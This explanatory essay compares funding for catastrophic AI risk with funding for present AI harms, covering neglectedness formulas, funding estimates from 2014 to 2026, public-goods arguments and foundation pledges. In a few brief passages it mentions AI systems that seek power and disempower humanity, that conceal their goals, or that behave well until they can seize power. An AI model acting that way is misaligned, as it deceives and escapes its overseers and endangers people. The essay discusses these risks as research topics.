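# What funding comparisons can and cannot show about which AI risks are neglected

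## What neglectedness means and how a funding share is calculated

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources a problem receives. Donors and researchers treat it as a sign that an extra dollar would do a lot of good, and they often cite it when they argue about which AI risks deserve more money. Those arguments involve two competing agendas. Work on present harms deals with injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, wrongful arrest, surveillance and fraud. Work on catastrophic risk deals with the chance that AI causes mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

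Suppose that funders spend $100 million a year on catastrophic risk and $400 million on present harms (both figures are invented). These totals alone don't show that catastrophic risk is neglected or that the next donation should go there. That conclusion also requires that the count included the right money, that the two problems are comparable in size, and that the next dollar does more good where the total is smaller. Size matters because a problem a quarter as large might reasonably get a quarter of the money. If the figures were reversed, the same argument for present harms would need the same three premises.

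### From a total to the next dollar

The usual tool for getting from current spending to the value of a further dollar is a formula in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a nonprofit that advises people on choosing careers. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. It has three factors:

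- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplied together, they give:

**scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar**

Scale is how much good would come from solving the problem entirely. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources, which is larger when the existing budget is small.

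Take the invented $100 million for catastrophic risk. Let solving the whole problem be worth 10,000 units of good, so that each percentage point solved is worth 100 units. Let a doubling of resources solve 10% of the problem. Spread evenly over the doubling, that makes 0.1 of a percentage point for each 1% of extra resources. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase. So:

100 units per point solved × 0.1 point solved per 1% more resources × 1% more resources per $1 million = 10 units per $1 million

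"Point solved" is in the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "1% more resources" cancels in the same way between the second and third factors, leaving units of good per dollar.

If present harms have the same scale and tractability, an extra $1 million on top of $400 million increases funding by 0.25% and does 2.5 units of good. Present harms receive four times as much money as the other agenda, so the next dollar does exactly a quarter as much good. We can infer this from the spending totals because the example holds scale and tractability equal. The next million would do 10 units of good on either agenda if solving present harms were worth 40,000 units, or if scale stayed equal and doubling resources would solve 40% of present harms. Anything above those values would reverse the ranking, even with the same spending totals.

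How much the first two factors vary in practice is therefore important. The scoring tables at 80,000 Hours let scale range over eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness over six and tractability over four. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues for a narrower range for tractability. Its baseline is a problem where doubling the resources solves 10% of it, and it assumes that each further doubling solves about the same share again. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, before 10% of it could be expected to be solved, and the post claims that most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times easier would be completely solved after one doubling, which is rare. On these assumptions, most problems fall within a factor of ten of the baseline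 in either direction.

Even that narrower range is much larger than a fourfold gap in spending. The 80,000 Hours scoring system supports the same conclusion. It gives two points for every tenfold difference, adds the points for scale, neglectedness and tractability, and treats a difference of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem is the better one to work on only when the gap reaches four points, a hundredfold difference. A fourfold difference in funding is worth about 1.2 points. By that standard, the invented totals can't show which problem is better to work on unless scale and tractability also favor the one with less funding.

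Anyone who can fill in all three factors in the formula already knows what the next dollar would achieve, and does not need to ask separately how neglected the problem is. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) points out that multiplying the factors, under suitably idealised definitions, is equivalent to calculating expected value. But the factors then stop being rules of thumb, and this is probably not how people use them. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024), written by the managing director of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, explains that the organisation treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness in areas where a direct estimate is too difficult or too prone to error. On this view, a low spending total is one piece of evidence about what the next dollar would achieve. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor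 of marginal impact* argues that it may be weak evidence in fields where other funders share one's values, know the facts and act somewhat rationally.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

"Neglected" can mean that a problem gets little money in absolute terms, that it gets less than it deserves, or that an extra dollar spent on it would do an unusual amount of good. A table of grants can show that a problem is neglected in the first sense, but someone might then use it to support a conclusion that depends on the third.

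The EA Forum wiki entry *Neglectedness* uses the absolute sense, equating neglectedness with the resources currently allocated to solving a problem. We can settle whether a problem is neglected in this sense by adding up those resources, at least once people agree on what to count.

*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* gives the everyday meaning of "neglected" as "improperly ignored" and argues that this makes the concept circular. If a neglected cause is one that people ignore relative to its cost-effectiveness, then its neglect cannot be evidence that it is cost-effective. The post proposes "crowdedness" as the word for the plain amount of money. The objection is fair, and it is especially relevant to AI, because saying that a risk gets less than it deserves requires a standard for what it deserves, and the two camps use different standards. One definition of neglectedness that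 Oesterheld collects is caring about a cause much more than the rest of society does. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that someone who cares about a thing X times more than the average person should expect X times the impact from working on it, as that person judges impact, and gives the interests of future generations as an example. Two people can therefore agree on every funding figure and still disagree about whether catastrophic risk gets as much as it deserves.

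*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* uses the remaining sense, explaining neglectedness as how much good an additional person would do by working on the problem, either directly or through donations. This is close to what the whole formula calculates, and it is what a donor wants to know. Oesterheld thinks the amount of money already spent and the gap between one's own values and society's matter only as proxies for this good.

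A problem can be neglected in one sense but not in others. Suppose errors in automated parking fines receive $5 million a year, and eliminating them entirely would be worth 100 units of good, or one unit per percentage point. An extra $1 million is a 20% increase, which, at the same tractability as before, solves two percentage points of the problem and does 2 units of good. This problem receives a twentieth of the money in the catastrophic-risk example, so it is far more neglected in absolute terms, but the next million does only a fifth as much good. It is also less neglected relative to its size, because it receives five times as much money per unit of good at stake as catastrophic risk does.

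Ageing plays some part in almost two thirds of global ill health, according to 80,000 Hours, but only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent its physical causes. It gets little direct funding, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the problem. But many scientists believe it is very hard to solve, and if they are right, another dollar may accomplish very little. Climate change drew about $600 billion of spending in 2020, so it is not neglected in absolute terms, but particular programmes within it can still get very little money. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* gives the example of climate advocacy from the political right, which most dedicated climate activists find repugnant and do not fund.

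80,000 Hours considers mass immunisation of children extremely effective, but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* corrects this inference. The fact that one cause has more money than another implies that the next dollar will do less good there only if both causes would respond identically to the same funding. If they would respond differently, the next dollar can still do more good in the better-funded cause.

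A four-to-one funding ratio between two AI agendas could be as large a mistake as it looks, or no mistake at all, because a very unequal split can still be the best one. Oehlsen describes a hypothetical grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers and other tumours killed roughly 7,420 people of that age in all high-income countries together. Seasonal preventive medicine for malaria costs between $5 and $6.50 per child per year. The grantmaker funds the best malaria projects first and works down the list until a further dollar saves as many children there as it would in cancer treatment. At that point it may be funding both, with far more going to malaria, and moving a dollar in either direction would gain nothing.

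### Where one agenda stops and the other starts

The two definitions at the start identify present harms by when they occur and catastrophic risks by how severe they are. Future harms that fall short of catastrophe, such as a decade of job losses among office workers replaced by AI, fit neither definition. Anyone tallying funding has to decide where to count money for research on these harms or leave it out.

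Some work also belongs to both. Auditing means testing a system for specified failures, and is often done by people outside the company that built it. An auditor may check whether a hiring model rejects equally qualified women more often than men, and the same staff can use the same methods to check whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen. Interpretability is research into the internal computations that produce a model's output. It could reveal that a lending model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, or that an advanced system is concealing its goals.

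Funding shares can change considerably depending on where this shared work is counted. Suppose $60 million of the invented $400 million for present harms pays for auditing and interpretability work that also addresses catastrophic risk. Moving it to the catastrophic risk category makes the totals $160 million for catastrophic risk and $340 million for present harms, and raises catastrophic risk's share from 20% to 32%. Counting it in both categories gives $160 million and $400 million, which add up to $560 million even though funders spent only $500 million.

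The breadth of each definition also matters. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it, and a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by changing its definition. Comparing wrongful arrests from face recognition with catastrophic risk as a whole would set a narrow problem against a broad one in this way. Under the guide's method, scale and neglectedness must also refer to the same problem. An advocate breaks this rule by measuring the scale of present harms across everything AI does to workers, borrowers and suspects, but counting only grants to AI-ethics research as funding. Comparing the risk of human extinction from all AI-related causes with the budgets of a few technical laboratories breaks it too.

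### The numerator and the denominator

A funding share is one agenda's spending divided by a chosen total. Both parts of the fraction involve choices.

The denominator can be all spending on AI risks and harms, or all spending on AI, including chips, data centres and salaries. With the original invented figures, spending on risks and harms is $500 million, and catastrophic risk receives 20% of it. If all AI spending is an invented $200 billion, catastrophic risk receives 0.05% and present harms receive 0.2%. Present harms receive four times as much as catastrophic risk under either denominator, so using the larger one does not help in deciding between them. It does change how neglected each looks. A 20% share seems modest, whereas 0.05% seems like an emergency, and 0.2% makes present harms look badly underfunded too.

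Counting only one kind of funder changes both the numerator and the denominator of the share. Suppose foundations give $80 million for catastrophic risk and $120 million for present harms, while governments and companies provide the rest of the funding. Catastrophic risk then receives 40% of foundation money, which is double its share of funding from all sources, and both percentages are correct.

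Timing is one difficulty in measuring the numerator. A commitment is money promised, often over several years, and a disbursement is money paid out. Suppose the $100 million for catastrophic risk includes a five-year commitment of $50 million, recorded in full in the year it was announced, although only $10 million was paid out that year. Counting disbursements instead lowers the agenda's funding to $60 million and its share to 13%.

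A larger difficulty is money that nobody labels as AI funding. Dedicated funding is money given or budgeted expressly for work on AI risks or harms. Non-dedicated funding serves general purposes, such as civil-rights enforcement or biosecurity, and also reduces an AI risk or harm. 80,000 Hours has the same problem with ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research that no one would classify as anti-ageing. It usually counts only direct effort and corrects for the omission in the tractability factor, because doubling a small direct budget will solve less of the problem if indirect work has already tried many of the promising approaches. This method is sound as long as the analyst applies it to both neglectedness and tractability. A funding share on its own has no tractability factor, so nothing corrects for the funding it omits.

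A funding share also does not show whether funding grew. If spending on catastrophic risk rises from $100 million to $150 million in a year while spending on present harms rises from $400 million to $850 million, catastrophic risk's share of the total falls from 20% to 15%, even though its researchers have 50% more to spend.

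## The case that catastrophic risk is the underfunded agenda

People who think catastrophic risk is underfunded usually argue that the stakes are enormous, very few people work on the problem, and markets and elections give almost nobody a reason to change this. The best-known advocates of this view are 80,000 Hours; the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about risks to humanity's survival; and Coefficient Giving, which is probably the field's largest funder.

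Their claim about stakes starts from the number of people who might live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years and each century brings one generation, a million generations are still to come, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. The guide compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today matter, but far worse if later generations matter too, because it prevents them from existing.

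80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* applies this to AI. It argues that companies will probably build systems with long-term goals, that such systems may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that they could disempower humanity. 80,000 Hours considers the argument strong but not decisive, and thinks even a small risk would justify the work. Passengers on a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing would likewise want people to make it safer.

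A few years ago, it was easy to argue that few people worked on the problem. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 profile by 80,000 Hours, called it "very neglected" and estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked on it directly. Ord wrote that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure its own technologies don't destroy it, according to Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*.

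In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* still described efforts to reduce the risks as "profoundly underfunded". It put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. The post calls for some caution because Coefficient wrote it to recruit other donors, though Coefficient was also putting its own money into the field.

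None of these comparisons includes money for present harms. Comparisons with spending on ice cream and climate change can help show that catastrophic risk gets little funding in absolute terms, or relative to the size of the risk, but not that it gets too little compared with work on wrongful arrests or biased lending.

### The estimates from 2014 to 2026

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, written in 2023 and updated in January 2025, lists three earlier estimates of annual spending: about $9 million in 2017, $40 million in 2019 and $10–50 million in 2020. These estimates don't form a single trend because they measure different things.

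The 2017 figure comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which in fact forecast $10.5 million for that year and called the forecast a very loose guess. It added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and tried to count money when researchers used it rather than when a donor announced it. It counted each industry researcher as roughly $300,000 of spending, including overheads and computing. This can exaggerate growth, because a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would count as about ten times as much spending without necessarily getting ten times as much done.

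80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated 2019 funding only from donors who identify with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019, because they often covered three or more years, and added a guess for other donors. It put AI funding at $40 million, or 10% of the movement's $416 million, and called its estimates "extremely rough". Valuing the work of about 430 highly engaged people at $100,000 each would roughly double the AI figure, but that value could be off by a factor of ten.

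Ord's estimate for 2020 spans a factor of five, so it is compatible with no growth since 2019 and also with a fall.

McAleese added up grants from the main funders' databases, counting money only once when one fund gave to another. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. He estimated that AI companies contribute $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. To get this figure, he multiplied the size of their safety teams by typical salaries and doubled the result to cover other costs. Academic research added about $11 million in 2023. These sources total a little over $120 million.

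His chart leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, received in 2021. The gift was more than eight times what the three funds gave in 2023. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to show a typical year's grants, but the omission makes the field look poorer than it was.

McAleese defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and says he chose this kind of research because he thinks it is more neglected and important in the long term. He does not measure spending on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation or effects on the labour market, so his total alone can't support a comparison between funding for catastrophic risks and funding for present harms. The Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate has the same limitation, because it excludes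 near-term AI policy.

The most recent figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, cover one funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

| Year | Amount | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending by two organisations that did almost all the work |
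| 2015 | $3.3 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending across the field |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending across the field |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Forecast of spending across the field |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Donations within effective altruism, partly averaged over three years |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord | Spending on reducing AI risk |
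| 2023 | About $80 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Grants from three funds |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Commitments by one funder |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | Commitments by one funder |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | Commitments by one funder, projected for the full year |

### Does almost nobody fund this now?

Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the roughly $336 million that McAleese counted for AI safety over the organisation's whole history. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is bigger than the entire field's budget in any year up to 2020, on the estimates above. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one research nonprofit that fall in the middle of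 Ord's range for all spending on AI risk in 2020.

Some of this growth reflects timing, because Coefficient reports commitments rather than disbursements. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. If the $1 billion in 2026 commitments were all spread over three years, it would fund about $330 million of work a year. Even without instalments from earlier grants, that is about 30 times the 2017 forecast.

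Whether the early claim still holds depends on the comparison. According to Wikiwand's summary of *The Precipice*, Ord put spending on targeted reduction of all existential risks at less than 0.001% of gross world product. The world economy now produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so 0.001% is a little over $1 billion. Coefficient's 2026 commitments to AI safety and biosecurity roughly reach that level on their own. The ice-cream comparison is still true, since people spend tens of billions of dollars a year on ice cream. But it was never a good measure of how neglected the field is, because it would have stayed true through almost any plausible growth in funding.

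The gap with climate change has probably narrowed. If climate philanthropy stayed at $9–15 billion, Coefficient's $1 billion alone would lower the ratio from about 20 to between 9 and 15. The earlier ratio also implies that philanthropists gave $450–750 million to AI safety and security in 2024, several times what Coefficient committed. Either other donors gave much more than McAleese's method would find, or Coefficient defined the field more broadly. Broader definitions are one reason critics' tallies can be much larger.

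Headcounts have grown more slowly than funding. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people at organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Because the analysis left out other organisations, 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand people now work on major AI risks. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000–4,000 people. Some AI risks other than loss of control have only tens of people working on them, according to 80,000 Hours.

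So the claim that "almost nobody funds this" is out of date for catastrophic AI risk as a whole, although it may still be right about particular parts. Coefficient has also changed its account of what is scarce, and now says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that most of the activities Coefficient would like to see have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Such a field may be short of people and ideas even when its main donor has plenty of money.

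### Why markets and governments might provide too little protection

The best argument for expecting catastrophic risk to be underfunded doesn't depend on these figures. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, makes it in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Human survival is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it, including those that don't help pay for it.

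Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard against an AI catastrophe costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to people alive today, spread evenly across the world's population. A country with 4% of the world's people would get $4 billion of the benefit. Paying for the safeguard alone would leave it $6 billion worse off, so its government has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. If every government waits, the safeguard goes unfunded even though it is worth ten times what it costs.

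Leigh writes this as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort to reduce the risk, MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort, and MPB is the part of that benefit that goes to whoever makes the effort.

Counting future people widens the gap. They can't vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them, so their interests affect policy only through the values of people alive now. Ordinary economic discounting also gives almost no weight to the interests of people far in the future. Leigh points out that at a rate of 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

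Not everyone accepts the appeal to future generations. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* adds that the appeal "overshoots" as a guide for democratic governments, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. But the free-riding problem doesn't depend on future people, since the whole $100 billion in the invented example goes to people who are already alive.

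Companies face a similar incentive. In Leigh's model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. A company keeps much of the profit from making its AI more capable, but shares the benefit of a better defence with everyone, including its rivals. 80,000 Hours adds that competition can push even a cautious developer to go faster if it believes a rival's plans are more dangerous than its own.

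There is some evidence that protection against rare disasters works this way. Leigh notes that governments had warning from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID arrived. Times Higher Education repeats Ord's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace work on extreme AI risk back to a small group of private donors, as one would expect if companies and governments had little reason to fund it.

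One objection is that companies already have a reason to make their products safe, since nobody wants a cleaning robot that tries to overpower its owner, so the market might solve the problem by default. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this convincing, but it is partly right. Companies will pay for safety research that also improves their products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began at OpenAI as safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. The public-goods argument applies better to research that doesn't improve the product, such as tests for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. If the argument is right, this kind of research should be much more underfunded than the kind companies can profit from.

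The argument also applies to present harms, though probably with less force. A bank whose lending model wrongly rejects people doesn't bear their losses, so it may also spend too little on prevention. But those people are alive, usually live in the same country as the bank, and can sue or vote. This is some reason to expect a larger shortfall for catastrophic risk, though confirming it would require checking what courts, regulators and donors do.

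The argument can't establish the size of the shortfall. In the invented example, India and China each have about 17% of the world's people, so either would gain about $17 billion and could sensibly pay the safeguard's $10 billion cost alone. If the safeguard cost $20 billion, neither would gain enough to justify paying for it alone. The gap between social and private benefit is the same in both cases, but the world may get the safeguard at $10 billion and probably won't at $20 billion.

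Philanthropy makes this harder to judge because some donors give specifically to fill the gap that governments and companies leave. The inequality in Leigh's lecture held when the field spent $10 million a year, and it still holds now that one funder expects to commit over $1 billion. Measuring the remaining gap therefore requires counting the money and deciding how much would be enough.

Leigh cites a 2025 calculation by the economist Charles Jones, who found that spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI could be justified even if we give no weight to future generations. His baseline result was above 8%. If those figures are anywhere near right, current spending is far too low. But they depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce that likelihood, and the public-goods argument doesn't include an estimate of either.

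## The case that present harms are the underfunded agenda

People who think present harms are underfunded point to injuries that have already happened, so they don't need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that researchers have documented these harms, that the people who suffer them have little money or influence, and that a few wealthy technology donors have built a separate field around dangers that may never occur.

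The best-known advocate of this view is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical-AI team. According to Time's *Timnit Gebru*, she lost that job in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the same paper in an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and her co-authors replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it steered discussion towards hypothetical risks. They criticised longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a leading moral priority,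 for ignoring "actual harms". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

They mainly propose regulation. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Grants can pay for the research and advocacy behind such rules but can't enact them, so philanthropic totals measure support for only part of what these critics want.

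Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, joined Gebru in a broader attack on the people who fund AI research. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls that people who feared superintelligence were once on the fringe of AI, where she could avoid them. Now, she says, they are at the forefront of the field's funding and are "preventing me from doing my job".

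*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes a similar argument through satire. It imagines a country that neglects the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and spends almost all its money on researchers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones. Greenwood writes that Americans are increasingly worried about jobs, scams, data centres and AI-inspired violence, while many of the best-funded safety organisations talk about superintelligence.

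### What the argument has to show

These critics claim that work on present harms gets too little money, that a small number of donors distorts which risks researchers study, and that money for catastrophic risk comes at the expense of present harms. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, work on present harms could be badly underfunded even if none of the money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to it.

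Documented injuries alone don't show that work on present harms is underfunded. Its advocates also need to count the money already going to the problem, including civil-rights enforcement that isn't labeled as AI work, and give some reason to think that more money would prevent more harm.

The victims' lack of influence is part of that reason. People harmed today often can't do much in practice, although their ability to sue or vote seemed to weaken the public-goods argument for present harms. Suppose a biased lending model costs each of 10,000 borrowers $2,000, and a lawsuit costs $50,000 (invented figures). The borrowers lose $20 million in total, but none has a financial reason to sue alone, and many won't know that a model rejected them. A class action could solve the problem without a donor, because lawyers can take a share of the damages, but somebody first has to pay to find the pattern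 of biased rejections.

### What foundations have promised and granted

Two coalitions of foundations have made large public commitments on the present-harms side. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million to mitigate AI harms and promote responsible use, according to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*. It isn't clear how much of this was new money. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) describes grantmaking "in the coming years", but MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* states that the foundations were "already investing" the money. None of the three announcements gives a period for the funding, so any annual figure has to assume one.

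The second commitment is easier to annualise. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, from October 2025, describes a five-year, $500 million initiative by ten foundations, which averages $100 million a year.

| Money | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten foundations, 2023 | More than $200 million | Not stated | $67 million over three years, or $40 million over five |
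| Humanity AI, 2025 | $500 million | Five years | $100 million |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to AI safety | Over $1 billion (projected) | Varies by grant | About $330 million if spread over three years |

The 2026 commitments of Coefficient, a single catastrophic-risk funder, are about ten times the annual average of Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations. If spread over three years, they are about three times that average per year, though Coefficient may make further commitments in 2027.

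Adding the two foundation commitments could count some money twice. Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Packard, Kapor and Omidyar Network belong to both coalitions, and much of the money consists of grants that each foundation makes separately towards shared aims. MacArthur describes Humanity AI's money as new investment, which makes double counting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Neither sum is purely for present harms. One aim of the 2023 coalition was to use AI to improve people's quality of life, and Omidyar Network, in its posting of the Ford announcement, wrote of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Humanity AI covers democracy, education, culture, labour and security, which includes automated credit and lending decisions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI's aim as loosening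 wealthy developers' grip on the technology, which is broader than preventing biased lending or wrongful arrests. On current pledges, Humanity AI therefore provides at most $100 million a year for present harms.

The grants announced so far are much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the coalition's pooled fund awarded $8 million in May 2026. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology each received $500,000. AI Now studies accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology works on civil rights and liberties. Another $3 million went to a programme of community discussions about AI in public libraries.

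The other $10 million in Mellon's headline figure was for an open call. Humanity AI (2026) launched it on 10 September with a deadline of 21 October, so in early October it had no recipients. *Open Call for Proposals* (Humanity AI, 2026) allows grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, but excludes projects that are primarily research. The call is also limited to education, labour and the economy, and the arts, which excludes the security category that covers lending decisions. An academic study of biased lending probably wouldn't qualify.

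Foundations in the coalition also make their own grants. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight grants, including $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. AI Now's grant is for work on national security, and the LSE's is for a global forum on AI and social science. Some of this money may help people AI systems have already injured, but little of it is specifically for them.

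These awards total $18 million in roughly the first year, compared with a pledged average of $100 million a year. The $18 million is a minimum because it excludes separate grants by the other nine foundations. A slow start is also unsurprising, since the pooled fund still had to hire an executive director when the coalition launched. But foundations have not yet awarded most of the $500 million, so DAIR and AI Now can't use that money to hire researchers.

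### Do a few donors decide which risks get studied?

There is good evidence that a few donors dominate catastrophic-risk funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied over 60% of the spending that McAleese counted for 2023. Most of their money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and from Jaan Tallinn.

Public lists of donors can understate how concentrated funding is. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The cryptocurrency donation the institute received that year was worth about 160 times as much.

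Some of the critics' larger figures cover more than spending on reducing catastrophic risk. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a summary of their paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that billionaires have contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to this bundle. Its list of people who hold these ideologies, or share their vision of the future, includes Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen as well as Moskovitz and Tallinn. The total also covers both of the camps into which Torres divides the movement: people who fear that advanced AI will kill everyone, and "accelerationists" who think this unlikely.

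The same problem affects Gebru's remark that Anthropic got hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, because money that helps a company build AI isn't a grant for safety research. The money is still relevant to her complaint about influence, since whoever finances a leading AI company can affect the whole field.

Concentrated funding doesn't by itself show that research is distorted. A donor who enters a field that nobody else will fund is bound to dominate it at first. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, years before ChatGPT, according to the Observer. To show distortion, critics would need evidence that researchers choose topics they consider less important because of who pays. One test would be to compare what researchers study after a donor enters or leaves a field with what they said beforehand that they wanted to study.

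People who made fortunes in technology also fund work on present harms. In 2017, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, an AI investor, put $10 million into a fund for AI ethics and governance, alongside eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations. The fund supported research on bias and accountability. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI are less likely than a single family to share one founder's blind spots, but researchers who depend on its grants also have to fit their proposals to its priorities.

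### Would the money have gone to present harms?

Whether catastrophic-risk funding takes money from present harms depends on what its donors would have done otherwise. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to catastrophic risk, and without that option would have given $60 million to global health, $35 million to animal welfare and $5 million to present AI harms. The gift displaces $5 million of work on present harms. In general:

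**money displaced = size of the gift × share that would have gone to present harms**

For the field's largest donors, that share is probably small. The Observer reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's other giving covers global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. In May 2026 Coefficient launched a $200 million fund for vaccines against a type of strep, which is more than all the Humanity AI grants identified above. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, the money would seem more likely to go to vaccines or animal welfare than to audits of hiring software.

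This evidence isn't conclusive, because donors made past grants when they could fund work on catastrophic risk, and they might have chosen differently without that option. Coefficient has also moved somewhat closer to AI's social effects. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists a call from Coefficient for $10–30 million of projects on health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might transform. If 5% of Coefficient's $1 billion in 2026 commitments would otherwise have gone to present harms, those groups would have lost $50 million, or about $17 million a year over three years. That annual amount is close to the $18 million in identifiable Humanity AI grants, so a small share of Coefficient's budget could make a noticeable difference to present-harm groups.

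Displacement is more plausible inside foundations that fund both kinds of work. If Omidyar Network has a fixed budget for AI, each dollar it spends on extreme harms leaves one less for current harms.

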